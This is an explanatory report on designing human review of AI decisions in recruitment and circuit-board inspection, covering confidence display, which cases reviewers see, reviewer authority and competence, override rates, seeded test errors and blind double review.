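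A factory can check whether a confidence figure is accurate by measuring its parts, but it has to do so under normal production conditions. Suppose a camera's 90% confidence in a defect is calibrated on a test set in which half the parts are defective. A defective part is then nine times as likely as a sound one to produce an image with that score. If only 1% of parts on the line are defective, the odds of a defect are 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, and the true probability is about 8%. An inspector who believes the 90% figure will reject many sound parts.

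Showing an AI's confidence beside its verdict can make people rely on the AI too much, even when that confidence is fairly well calibrated, as it was in Jain and colleagues' experiment. The researchers had more success using confidence to decide which sentences people should check. When confidence was above 62%, the AI's verdict stood, and people judged the rest. Accuracy was 87.7% for the AI alone, 89.3% with this division of labour and 91.3% when the people also saw the AI's quotations.

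These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers picked a cut-off that worked well on the same sentences. Several people also rated each sentence, which few employers could afford. Nobody looked at the other 85% of sentences, and an employer that handled rejections this way would be making automated decisions in the legal sense.

Reviewers may welcome a focus on difficult cases. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants in four workshops had 20 minutes to check how an AI had marked 82 test answers. Many tried to check every answer, which they found frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical errors or making sure borderline answers got a fair mark.

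A cut-off can also make a small difference in confidence look like a large one. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, a red triangle appeared beside any finding with an AI confidence of 60% or more. Radiologists who saw the triangles from the start reported 20% of the findings just below this limit and 48% of those just above it. Those who judged the X-rays before seeing the triangles reported 25% and 40%, a 15-point rise that must come mostly from the X-rays. The triangle therefore probably accounts for about 13 points of the 28-point rise among radiologists who saw it from the start.

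### Giving a reason for either decision

If reviewers have to write a reason only when they override the software, accepting its output is always less work. A recruiter who is only slightly inclined to disagree may let a rejection stand to avoid typing. Asking for a reason in both cases removes this difference. The reason should name a fact that someone else could check, such as a missing qualification, and not just repeat the output, as "score too low" does.

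There is little direct evidence for requiring reviewers to give reasons. It also lets a manager see how a reviewer behaves, which can have side effects. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers received recommendations that were right 85% of the time, and they followed the recommendations less when an HR evaluator could see how much they relied on them. A recruiter who has to justify every agreement might likewise override some correct decisions to look independent.

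Writing reasons for 300 rejections at 20 seconds each would take an hour and 40 minutes, and reviewers would probably soon start pasting stock phrases. Ticking criteria on a short list is quicker, but it is also easier to do without opening the CV.

### A ranked list, redesigned

Suppose a recruiter opens a list of 400 applicants ranked by score. The software recommends rejecting the bottom 360, and the recruiter can confirm all the rejections with one button.

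The redesign mixes all 400 applications in random order, because a recruiter working through the bottom 360 would know that the software had rejected them all, even if the scores were hidden.

| Screen | What the recruiter sees and does | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the original CV beside five job criteria, with no score, rank or summary, and marks each criterion as met, not met or unclear | Rating criteria: tested in hiring, without AI. Hiding the score: mostly borrowed from other tasks |
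| 2 | Chooses "advance", "reject" or "unsure" | Borrowed from judging guilt, reading X-rays and general questions |
| 3 | Sees the lines of the CV that the software matched to each criterion, and can change the decision | Borrowed from fact-checking |
| 4 | Names the criterion and the place in the CV that settled the decision | Untested |
| 5 | If the recruiter is unsure or disagrees with the software, a second recruiter completes screens 1 and 2 and decides | Borrowed from recombined judgements in other tasks; sending on unsure cases is untested |

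An applicant might list her licence under "Training", where the software misses it, and score 34. On the old screen, the recruiter sees the 34 and confirms the rejection. On the new one, the recruiter looks for the licence, finds it and chooses "advance". Screen 3 then shows no matching text for that criterion, which reveals the software's mistake. The second recruiter reads the CV without knowing about the disagreement over the licence. The original document matters because, as Punzi and colleagues point out, software has difficulty extracting information from CVs with varied layouts and wording.

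*Increasing systematicity leads to better selection decisions* supports screen 1. Its participants chose among job applicants using procedures with different amounts of structure. In the most structured version, they rated each applicant on job-related criteria while reading the CVs. Evidence on when to show a ranking is weaker. In a laboratory hiring task with 122 participants, those who received a software ranking after reading the applications were more satisfied with their decisions, but this doesn't show that they chose better people.

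The new procedure is slow. If each application takes two minutes for the first two screens together, 30 seconds for the third and 20 seconds for the reason, 400 applications take nearly 19 hours. If a third of them also need a second recruiter for two minutes, the total is about 23 hours. An employer that can't spare that much time could use the procedure for a random sample of applications and would at least learn how often its recruiters and its software disagree.

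Much of this design comes from other tasks, so it needs a trial with recruiters. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) recommends comparing at least four arrangements: a person alone, a person with the AI's prediction, a person who also sees reasons linked to evidence, and a system that hands over difficult cases or asks for more information. It also proposes measuring how often people correct the software, how long they take, and how serious the remaining errors are.

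### A pass or fail light, redesigned

An inspector at a re-check station picks up each circuit board that the camera rejected, sees a red light and looks for a defect. The light doesn't show where to look or whether the board failed narrowly. An inspector who finds nothing will probably return the board to the line. Siemens workers who saw only a score did this too often.

| Screen | What the inspector sees and does | Experimental support |
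|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compares a photograph of the board, with a heat map of suspicious spots, with a picture of a faultless board | Heat map: tested in a factory, together with a score. Heat map without a score: untested |
| 2 | Chooses "sound", "defective" or "unsure" | "Unsure": borrowed from general questions |
| 3 | Picks what the marked spot turned out to be, such as a missing component, dust or a reflection | Untested |
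| 4 | Sends an unsure board to an electrical test | Untested, but a second inspector was ineffective in a production experiment |

If the map marks an empty place where the reference picture shows a capacitor, the inspector chooses "defective" and "missing component". If it marks a bright patch that moves when the board is tilted, the inspector chooses "sound" and "reflection". A long run of reflections would be a reason to check the lamp. Screen 4 uses a test because a second inspector didn't help with unsure cases in See's experiment.

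This design lets the inspector see the camera's light before judging the board. Everyone at a re-check station knows that the camera has failed the board, so hiding the light would achieve nothing unless the factory mixed in boards that had passed. In the earlier example, the camera flags 347 boards in 10,000. Adding 347 passed boards would double the inspector's work to nearly six hours and halve the share of defective boards from one in seven to one in 14, which makes defects easier to miss. The Siemens workers corrected nearly all of the software's errors with the map visible from the start, so a factory has little reason to add that work for ordinary products.

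For boards used in brakes or medical devices, it may be worth showing inspectors the passed boards too, and revealing the heat map only after they have searched the photograph themselves. Otherwise they might see an empty map and stop looking. The evidence for this order comes from the veterinary radiologists, and it suggests that the benefit is smaller when the stakes are high. For findings that needed immediate care, they reported 67% of the AI's flags when they saw the flags from the start and 65% when they made their own judgment first, so most of the radiologists were apparently already looking for themselves.

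## How should the reviewer's job be designed and tested?

A well-designed display doesn't help a recruiter who has 12 seconds per application, or an inspector whose supervisor complains whenever the line stops. The employer also has to decide which cases the reviewer sees, how much time and authority the reviewer gets, and how the reviewer stays skilled enough to spot mistakes. It then has to test whether the reviewer actually catches them.

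### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. The table lists the job requirements that follow from each condition.

| Condition | Meaning | Recruiter | Inspector or operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can change the outcome | Can advance a rejected applicant before the rejection goes out | Can remove a part, take manual control or stop the machine |
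| Epistemic access | Knows enough about the situation and the possible actions | Sees the whole application and knows where the software tends to fail | Sees the part or the original readings, and hears about changes in materials |
| Self-control | Can choose an action and carry it through | Has time to read and isn't exhausted | Changes tasks before attention fades |
| Fitting intentions | Wants to reduce the risk | Doesn't lose a bonus when a vacancy takes longer to fill | Doesn't lose a bonus when the line stops |

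Reviewers need real power to change an outcome. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. A recruiter who can click "advance" only after the software has filled every interview slot also has only a pseudo-option.

A conscientious reviewer can still have conflicting duties. In one example, an HR manager has to invite only the best candidates but also prevent unfair rejections. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite more people who look weaker on paper, the manager can't do both. An employer could give the fairness check to someone else, or reserve a few interview places for overrides so that reinstating one applicant doesn't mean dropping another.

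Boredom can weaken a reviewer's self-control and intention to do the job well. Sterz and colleagues note that people in badly designed jobs may stop trying, or override correct outputs just to feel needed. Faas and colleagues apply SMART, a model from work psychology which holds that good work is stimulating, builds mastery, leaves people some autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. The people in their workshops wanted a clear role, some insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a meaningful contribution and contact with other reviewers. A recruiter who reviews rejections in the morning and interviews candidates in the afternoon has a job closer to what they described than one who confirms rejections all day.

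Sterz and colleagues derived the conditions by argument, not experiment, and deliberately left open how much of each is enough. They also argue that anyone who meets the first three is morally responsible for the outcome, so an employer can't fairly blame a reviewer it gave no time, information or power to act. Reviewers may see it this way too. In a drone-crash experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people given no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those given a choice, and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash.

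### Who watches what

A recruiter who reads one application at a time can't see that the software rejects women more often than men, and an inspector can't retrain a camera's software. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into three layers. People in the real-time layer correct individual outputs before they cause harm. People in the systemic layer review many outputs over days or weeks and repair or retrain the system. People in the compliance layer enforce laws and contracts.

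The researchers offer a template for recording who does what in each layer, and fill it in for the scored video interview described at the start. The system can make more transcription errors for applicants whose first language isn't English, which may lower their scores.

| Video interview | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Hiring manager | Technician | Compliance officer |
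| Question | Is the score usable for this applicant? | Is the system working properly across applicants? | Do the reported problems amount to unfairness? |
| Watches | Audio quality, transcription errors, accents and dialects | Technical benchmarks, fairness measures, shifts in the scores of different groups | Reports from the other two |
| Can do | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently | Warn the others or stop the scoring | Warn the others, stop the scoring or propose a remedy |

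When Gaube and colleagues filled in the template, they noticed that two people with formal oversight duties might each leave a problem to the other. The completed template still sets aside no hours for checking, though it lists large numbers of applicants and limited time as a risk. It also leaves everyone to decide when to intervene, so a technician could watch one group's scores fall for weeks without the template requiring any action.

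The following template applies Gaube and colleagues' layers to the circuit board line from earlier sections and adds rows for time and for a fixed trigger. It is an illustration. Gaube and colleagues didn't complete a template for a factory themselves.

| Circuit board line | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Inspector at the re-check station | Process engineer | Quality manager who doesn't report to production |
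| Question | Is this board defective? | Has the camera, the light or the product changed? | Is the line fit to supply this customer? |
| Watches | The board, its heat map and a faultless reference | Daily rejection rate, tests of boards that inspectors cleared | Customer returns, records of stops, time per board |
| Can do | Scrap, clear or test the board, or stop the line | Clean the lens, change the camera's limit, order extra tests | Hold a batch, stop deliveries, start a recall |
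| Time | 30 seconds per board, more on request | One hour per shift | Half a day per week |
| Must act when | Three boards in a row show the same defect | The rejection rate doubles or halves | A defective board reaches a customer |

The figures in the last two rows are starting points that a factory would have to adjust. They are mainly useful for showing when someone has failed to act. For example, if the rejection rate doubles and the engineer does nothing, everyone can see that the engineer was responsible for responding.

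### Which cases a person should see

Suppose 20,000 people apply to an employer in a year and the software rejects 18,000 of them. A recruiter needs three minutes to read an application properly.

| What recruiters read | Applications | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every application | 20,000 | 1,000 hours |
| Every rejection | 18,000 | 900 hours |
| The tenth of applications closest to the cut-off score | 2,000 | 100 hours |
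| A random sample of rejections | 600 | 30 hours |

Reading everything would take six full-time recruiters about a month, which removes much of the reason for buying the software. The quicker options serve different purposes. Suppose the recruiters judge 30 of the 600 sampled rejections, or 5%, to be wrong. If their judgement is sound, the true share is probably between 3.5% and 7%, which means the software has wrongly rejected about 630 to 1,260 people. Checking the sample corrects only 30 of these rejections, but it also gives clues to the cause. If 20 of the 30 applicants have foreign qualifications, the recruiters can next read every rejected application that lists one.

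Reading the uncertain cases aims to correct as many decisions as possible for the time spent. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, worked out a way to choose these cases. The AI has to give each case a calibrated probability *x*, for example a 70% chance that a statement is true. If the AI decides alone, it picks the more likely answer and is right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*), which here is 70%. Let V(*x*) be the share of such cases that people get right when they see the figure *x*. A person should then decide only where

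V(x) > max(x, 1 − x).

The economists call V a sufficient statistic because an employer doesn't need to know why people make mistakes. Measuring V captures the combined effect of laziness, overconfidence and distrust of the AI. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the employer chose the cases or worded the message.

Agarwal and colleagues measured V by having 1,501 people in the United States each judge 30 factual statements, with an AI's probability shown beside every statement. People did better than the AI when its figure was between 33% and 69%. When the figure was 50%, no better than a guess, they were right 62% of the time. Outside this range, they would have done better to follow the AI. The researchers used these results to predict the accuracy of five arrangements, then tested the arrangements on a new group and found that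 every prediction was within two percentage points of the result.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| People, without the AI's figures | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's figure for every statement | 72.3% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise, without its figures | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise, with its figures | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases produced nearly all of the gain. Showing people the AI's figure on the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance, so reviewers can judge those cases about as well without it.

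People did worse on the confident cases mainly because they overestimated their own judgement, not because they distrusted the AI. Of the statements that participants rated as certainly false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's neglect of the AI's information would have raised it by only 0.1 points. If recruiters are similar, a record of their own mistakes would help them more than a course on how well the software works. But recruiters may differ, since the researchers note that radiologists in an earlier study judged their own ability well but gave too little weight to the AI.

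Better software leaves fewer cases for people to decide. In the August 2026 revision of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o, the model in the experiment, with GPT-5.6 Sol, which could also search the web. The share of statements that people should decide fell from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the benefit of involving people fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. These calculations assume that people would respond to the newer model's figures as they did to the older one's.

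A factory could apply the method directly by showing inspectors a few hundred boards it has already tested, along with the camera's figures, and plotting both accuracy curves. An employer that doesn't know which rejected applicants would have done well can't plot either curve. It can still send recruiters the applications near the cut-off, but it would be guessing that the software is least reliable there.

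The definition of an uncertain case should also reflect what each error costs. The experiment counted both kinds of error equally, which puts the point of greatest doubt at 50%. Suppose missing a defective board costs 50 times as much as scrapping a good one. The factory should then scrap any board with a defect probability above 1 in 51, or about 2%, unless someone can examine it more closely. Inspectors should therefore focus on boards near 2%, even though these are almost certainly sound by the camera's estimate.

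Reviewing only uncertain cases misses the mistakes that software makes with high confidence. Software that overlooks a licence or has learned a bias can give a suitable applicant a score far below the cut-off. The employer in the example could review both the 2,000 applications near the cut-off and the random sample of 600. This would take up to 130 hours, about an eighth of the time for a full review, and the sample would show whether the software is also making errors far from the cut-off.

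### Authority to stop and time to look

Under *jidoka*, a principle of Toyota's production system, work should stop when something goes wrong so that defects don't reach the next station. Toyota traces the principle to an automatic loom invented by Sakichi Toyoda, the father of the carmaker's founder. The loom stopped by itself when a thread broke, so it didn't go on weaving faulty cloth and one person could look after several machines.

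On the assembly line, workers apply the principle with the *andon* cord, which some plants have replaced with a button. A worker who notices a problem pulls the cord, a signal shows where the problem is, and a team leader comes to help. The line stops only if they haven't solved the problem by the time the car reaches a fixed point. The worker doesn't have to be sure that a stop is justified before pulling the cord, because the pull starts a short investigation by two people.

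Hiring managers have less power in Gaube and colleagues' template. A manager who sees ten garbled transcripts in a row can ignore the scores for those ten applicants and report the problem, but only the technician or the compliance officer can stop the scoring. Meanwhile, other managers may keep rejecting applicants because of similar transcripts. An employer could give every recruiter the equivalent of an andon cord. Pulling it would hold all unsent rejections for that vacancy, and a technician would have until the next day to explain the pattern. If nobody responded, the rejections would stay on hold. A day's delay matters little in most recruitment, so false alarms would do less harm than they do on a production line.

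People won't pull a cord that stops the line if doing so gets them into trouble. Sterz and colleagues suggest that having to report overrides can deter reviewers from making them. Managers can reduce this deterrent by keeping the record of a stop as short as the record of an approval, and by never ranking workers by how often they stop the line. They should measure how quickly help arrives instead. Workers also need to hear what came of their alarms, or they may conclude that nobody investigates.

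Productivity targets can make a review ineffective even when nobody objects to overrides. Gaube and colleagues list targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs among the factors that undermine oversight. Their hiring example has a mild version of this problem, because the hiring manager is responsible for finishing quickly and the employer measures the time taken to fill a job.

Suppose an employer expects a recruiter to decide 40 applications an hour. Reading one properly takes three minutes, and confirming the software's decision unread takes 12 seconds. The recruiter can meet the target only by reading 18 or fewer and confirming the rest unread, even though nobody has told them to skip any. The employer should first work out how long a proper check takes, then decide how many it can afford. If it can't pay for more than 18 an hour, it should choose those 18 by a rule, so that the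 recruiter doesn't just read whatever comes first.

### Keeping reviewers competent

A reviewer who never does the underlying work may lose the skill to judge it. There is little evidence of this in industry, but Bainbridge's argument about operators and the results from Polish colonoscopy clinics justify some modest precautions.

Recruiters can practise on the random sample. If ten recruiters divide the 600 rejections and read the applications without seeing the scores, each gets three hours of practice a year at no extra cost. That is probably too little to maintain a skill, so an employer might also have recruiters fill an occasional vacancy without the software. A manufacturer could turn off the inspectors' heat map for one batch of boards a week and test those boards electrically afterwards. Operators of a dangerous process can use a simulator to practise starting up, shutting down and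 handling a failed sensor. An oven operator can take manual control during a quiet shift with the automatic limits still in place.

Rotating reviewers between tasks breaks up long periods of watching a screen on which little happens, and lets them learn things the screen doesn't show. An inspector who spends part of the week assembling boards learns which components tend to shift, and a recruiter who visits the teams they recruit for sees what the job requires. But each person has to learn more than one job, and a factory with strict qualifications for inspectors may have few people it can rotate.

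Firms also need entry-level workers who can become experienced reviewers. For *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy. On average, the managers expected AI to reduce hiring of both entry-level and experienced workers over the next two years, with a significantly larger reduction for entry-level workers. Rost and Stephany had predicted that managers would expect to hire more experienced workers.

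The survey also included an experiment in which managers imagined a lasting need for more staff, either for standardised tasks or for complex ones requiring judgement. Managers given the complex tasks were 0.54 points less willing on a five-point scale to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, and they attached slightly more importance to human oversight, by 0.15 points. Beginners may therefore lose the simple tasks through which people have usually learned a trade, while firms still want the judgement that comes from learning it.

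These are expectations, and actual hiring may differ. Rost and Stephany call the evidence on young workers contested. One German study found no statistically significant link between exposure to AI and lower employment of young people after controlling for remote work and the recession.

An employer can still work out how many beginners it needs. Suppose a plant has 20 experienced inspectors and two leave each year. If it takes five years to train an inspector and half the beginners leave before then, the plant has to hire four beginners a year to keep 20 inspectors. If it stops hiring for three years, it won't notice a shortage until five years after the first missed intake, and the shortage will then grow to six inspectors over three years. It could hire experienced people from other firms, unless those firms have also stopped training beginners.

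### Why the override rate misleads

How often reviewers override the software, the simplest figure for judging them, shows almost nothing about whether their overrides are right. In the following example, two reviewers each check 1,000 decisions, 50 of which the software got wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 50 | 50 |
| Overrides that correct an error | 40 | 5 |
| Errors left after the review | 20 | 90 |

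Reviewers A and B both override 5% of decisions, the same share that the software gets wrong. A cuts the number of errors by more than half, while B nearly doubles it. A change in the override rate over time is no easier to interpret. If the rate falls from 5% to 2%, the software may have improved, or the reviewer may have stopped checking its decisions.

The override rate can still be useful. If one inspector overrides ten times as often as colleagues who see the same mix of parts, a supervisor should find out why. The time spent on each case and a record of the files opened can show that the reviewer made no check, but not whether a check was any good.

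### Planting known mistakes

Employers can measure a reviewer's accuracy with seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real cases. In hiring, the employer invents an application that clearly meets every requirement and gives it a low score and a recommendation to reject. On an inspection line, someone marks a defective board invisibly and places it among boards that the camera passed. The reviewer knows that tests happen but not which cases are tests.

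If a reviewer catches all *n* seeded errors, the true miss rate could still be above zero. A reviewer with miss rate *p* has a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of catching all of them. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, which is approximately

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if a reviewer catches all 60 seeded errors, the employer can be 95% confident that the reviewer's miss rate is below about 5%. One miss in 60 raises that limit to just under 8%. Ten seeded errors are too few, because a reviewer who misses a fifth of errors would still catch all ten about one time in nine.

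If one application in 50 is a test, a recruiter has to read 3,000 applications to see 60 tests, which takes 150 hours. An employer can get a result sooner by pooling a team's tests, but the result describes only the team's average. If ten recruiters each catch all six of their seeded errors, the team's average miss rate is probably below 5%, but six tests are too few to rule out a miss rate of almost 40% for any one recruiter.

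The employer also has to seed correct decisions. Otherwise, a recruiter who advanced every applicant would look perfect, having advanced all 60 qualified applicants the software had rejected. Adding 60 unsuitable applicants whom the software correctly rejected would show how often the recruiter overturns correct decisions.

Airports have long used this kind of test. Their X-ray machines can project stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto pictures of real bags, a method called threat image projection. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that it serves several purposes. It makes threats less rare, so screeners are less inclined to give up the search early. It tells them immediately whether they were right, which they almost never learn in real work. It also lets the airport measure each screener's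 hit rate. At many airports, EU rules require screeners whose rate is below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they can work again.

At the European airport in the study, screeners detected 88% of the projected threats. The researchers asked 51 of its screeners to rate how realistic 600 of these images looked. After correcting for the extra missed threats in this sample, they found that 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely situation. Some threats seemed to pass through another object in the bag or float at an odd angle, and others lay where no attacker would hide them. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% for those projected onto a bag.

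Unrealistic tests make the hit rate less trustworthy. Screeners who recognise a test because the gun appears to float in the image may score well without being good at finding real guns, and may start to look for flaws in the picture instead of weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the method still serves its purpose because two-thirds of the images looked realistic. But they did not measure whether screeners who get such tests find more real threats. The argument that they do relies on separate findings that people miss rare targets more often and that feedback improves motivation and performance.

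Employers would also find it hard to create test cases that reviewers don't recognise as tests. Recruiters may recognise invented CVs if they all come from the same chatbot, so it is safer to adapt old applications with personal details removed. A factory should use boards that really failed in the field, because an inspector can easily spot a component that someone has scratched off with a screwdriver. It also needs to account for every test board at the end of the shift, or a defective one could be shipped to a customer.

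Seeded errors also change the work they measure. If an inspector normally sees one defective board in several thousand and the factory adds one in every hundred, the inspector will probably search more carefully. The measured miss rate is then valid only while the tests continue. This is a reason to run the tests at a steady rate all year instead of in a one-week audit.

### Second readings and follow-up

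A second reviewer can find mistakes that nobody planted. How well this works depends largely on whether the second reviewer sees the first one's answer. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports two experiments on this question, in which people searched images modelled on mammograms for rare targets. In each experiment, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, with one partner searching after the other.

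When the second person couldn't see the first one's marks, Cymek found no sign that either made less effort than people working alone. The pairs found more targets than single inspectors but also raised more false alarms. When the second person could see the marks, they spent significantly less time searching. They found about as many targets as the first inspector and raised fewer false alarms. In both experiments, pairs found more targets than people working alone, so even a second reviewer who makes less effort can improve detection.

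Having two reviewers work at the same time may be worse. Cymek describes an earlier experiment in a simulated chemical plant in which two people shared the job of checking automated decisions. Each checked so much less that together they checked no more than one person working alone. A plant that puts a second operator in the control room should therefore give each operator separate readings to check.

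Blind double review also allows an estimate of how many errors both people missed. Suppose two recruiters independently read the same 600 rejections. One marks 30 as wrong, the other marks 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second recruiter has found 18 of the first one's 30 errors, or 60%. If the second recruiter finds 60% of all errors, then the 24 marked are 60% of the total, and the total is

30 × 24 / 18 = 40.

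Together the recruiters have marked 36, so an estimated four or so remain. The estimate is too low if some mistakes are hard for everyone to see, such as those caused by a biased criterion. It also counts every mark as a real error, so the recruiters should first discuss the 18 applications on which they disagreed. The second reading takes another 30 hours.

Rereading an application can't show how the applicant would have done. To find out, an employer has to interview some of the applicants the software rejected. Suppose it picks 60 of the 18,000 rejected applicants at random and interviews them alongside the software's choices, without telling the interviewers which group each person is in. At €100 per interview, the audit costs €6,000. If six of the 60 succeed, the success rate among all rejected applicants is probably between 5% and 20%. If half of the software's choices succeed, the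 software is useful but is probably still rejecting at least 900 people who would pass an interview.

Interviewers make mistakes too, so the employer should hire the successful applicants on the usual terms and later compare their performance with that of other new employees. Six people are too few for a comparison, but several years of audits may provide enough. The audits would also give the software's developers data they lack on how people with low scores perform in the job.

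In a factory, follow-up is cheaper if it concentrates on the parts most likely to be defective. In the earlier example of 10,000 circuit boards, the camera passed 9,653, of which only one was defective. A random sample of 600 of these would have a 6% chance of including the defective board. The inspector returned about 201 flagged boards to the line, and about seven of those were defective. An electrical test of all 201 would find most of the defective boards that the camera and inspector had missed. When a customer returns a faulty board, the factory can use its serial number to look up the stored photograph and the inspector's decision, and see whether the camera missed the defect or the inspector cleared the board.
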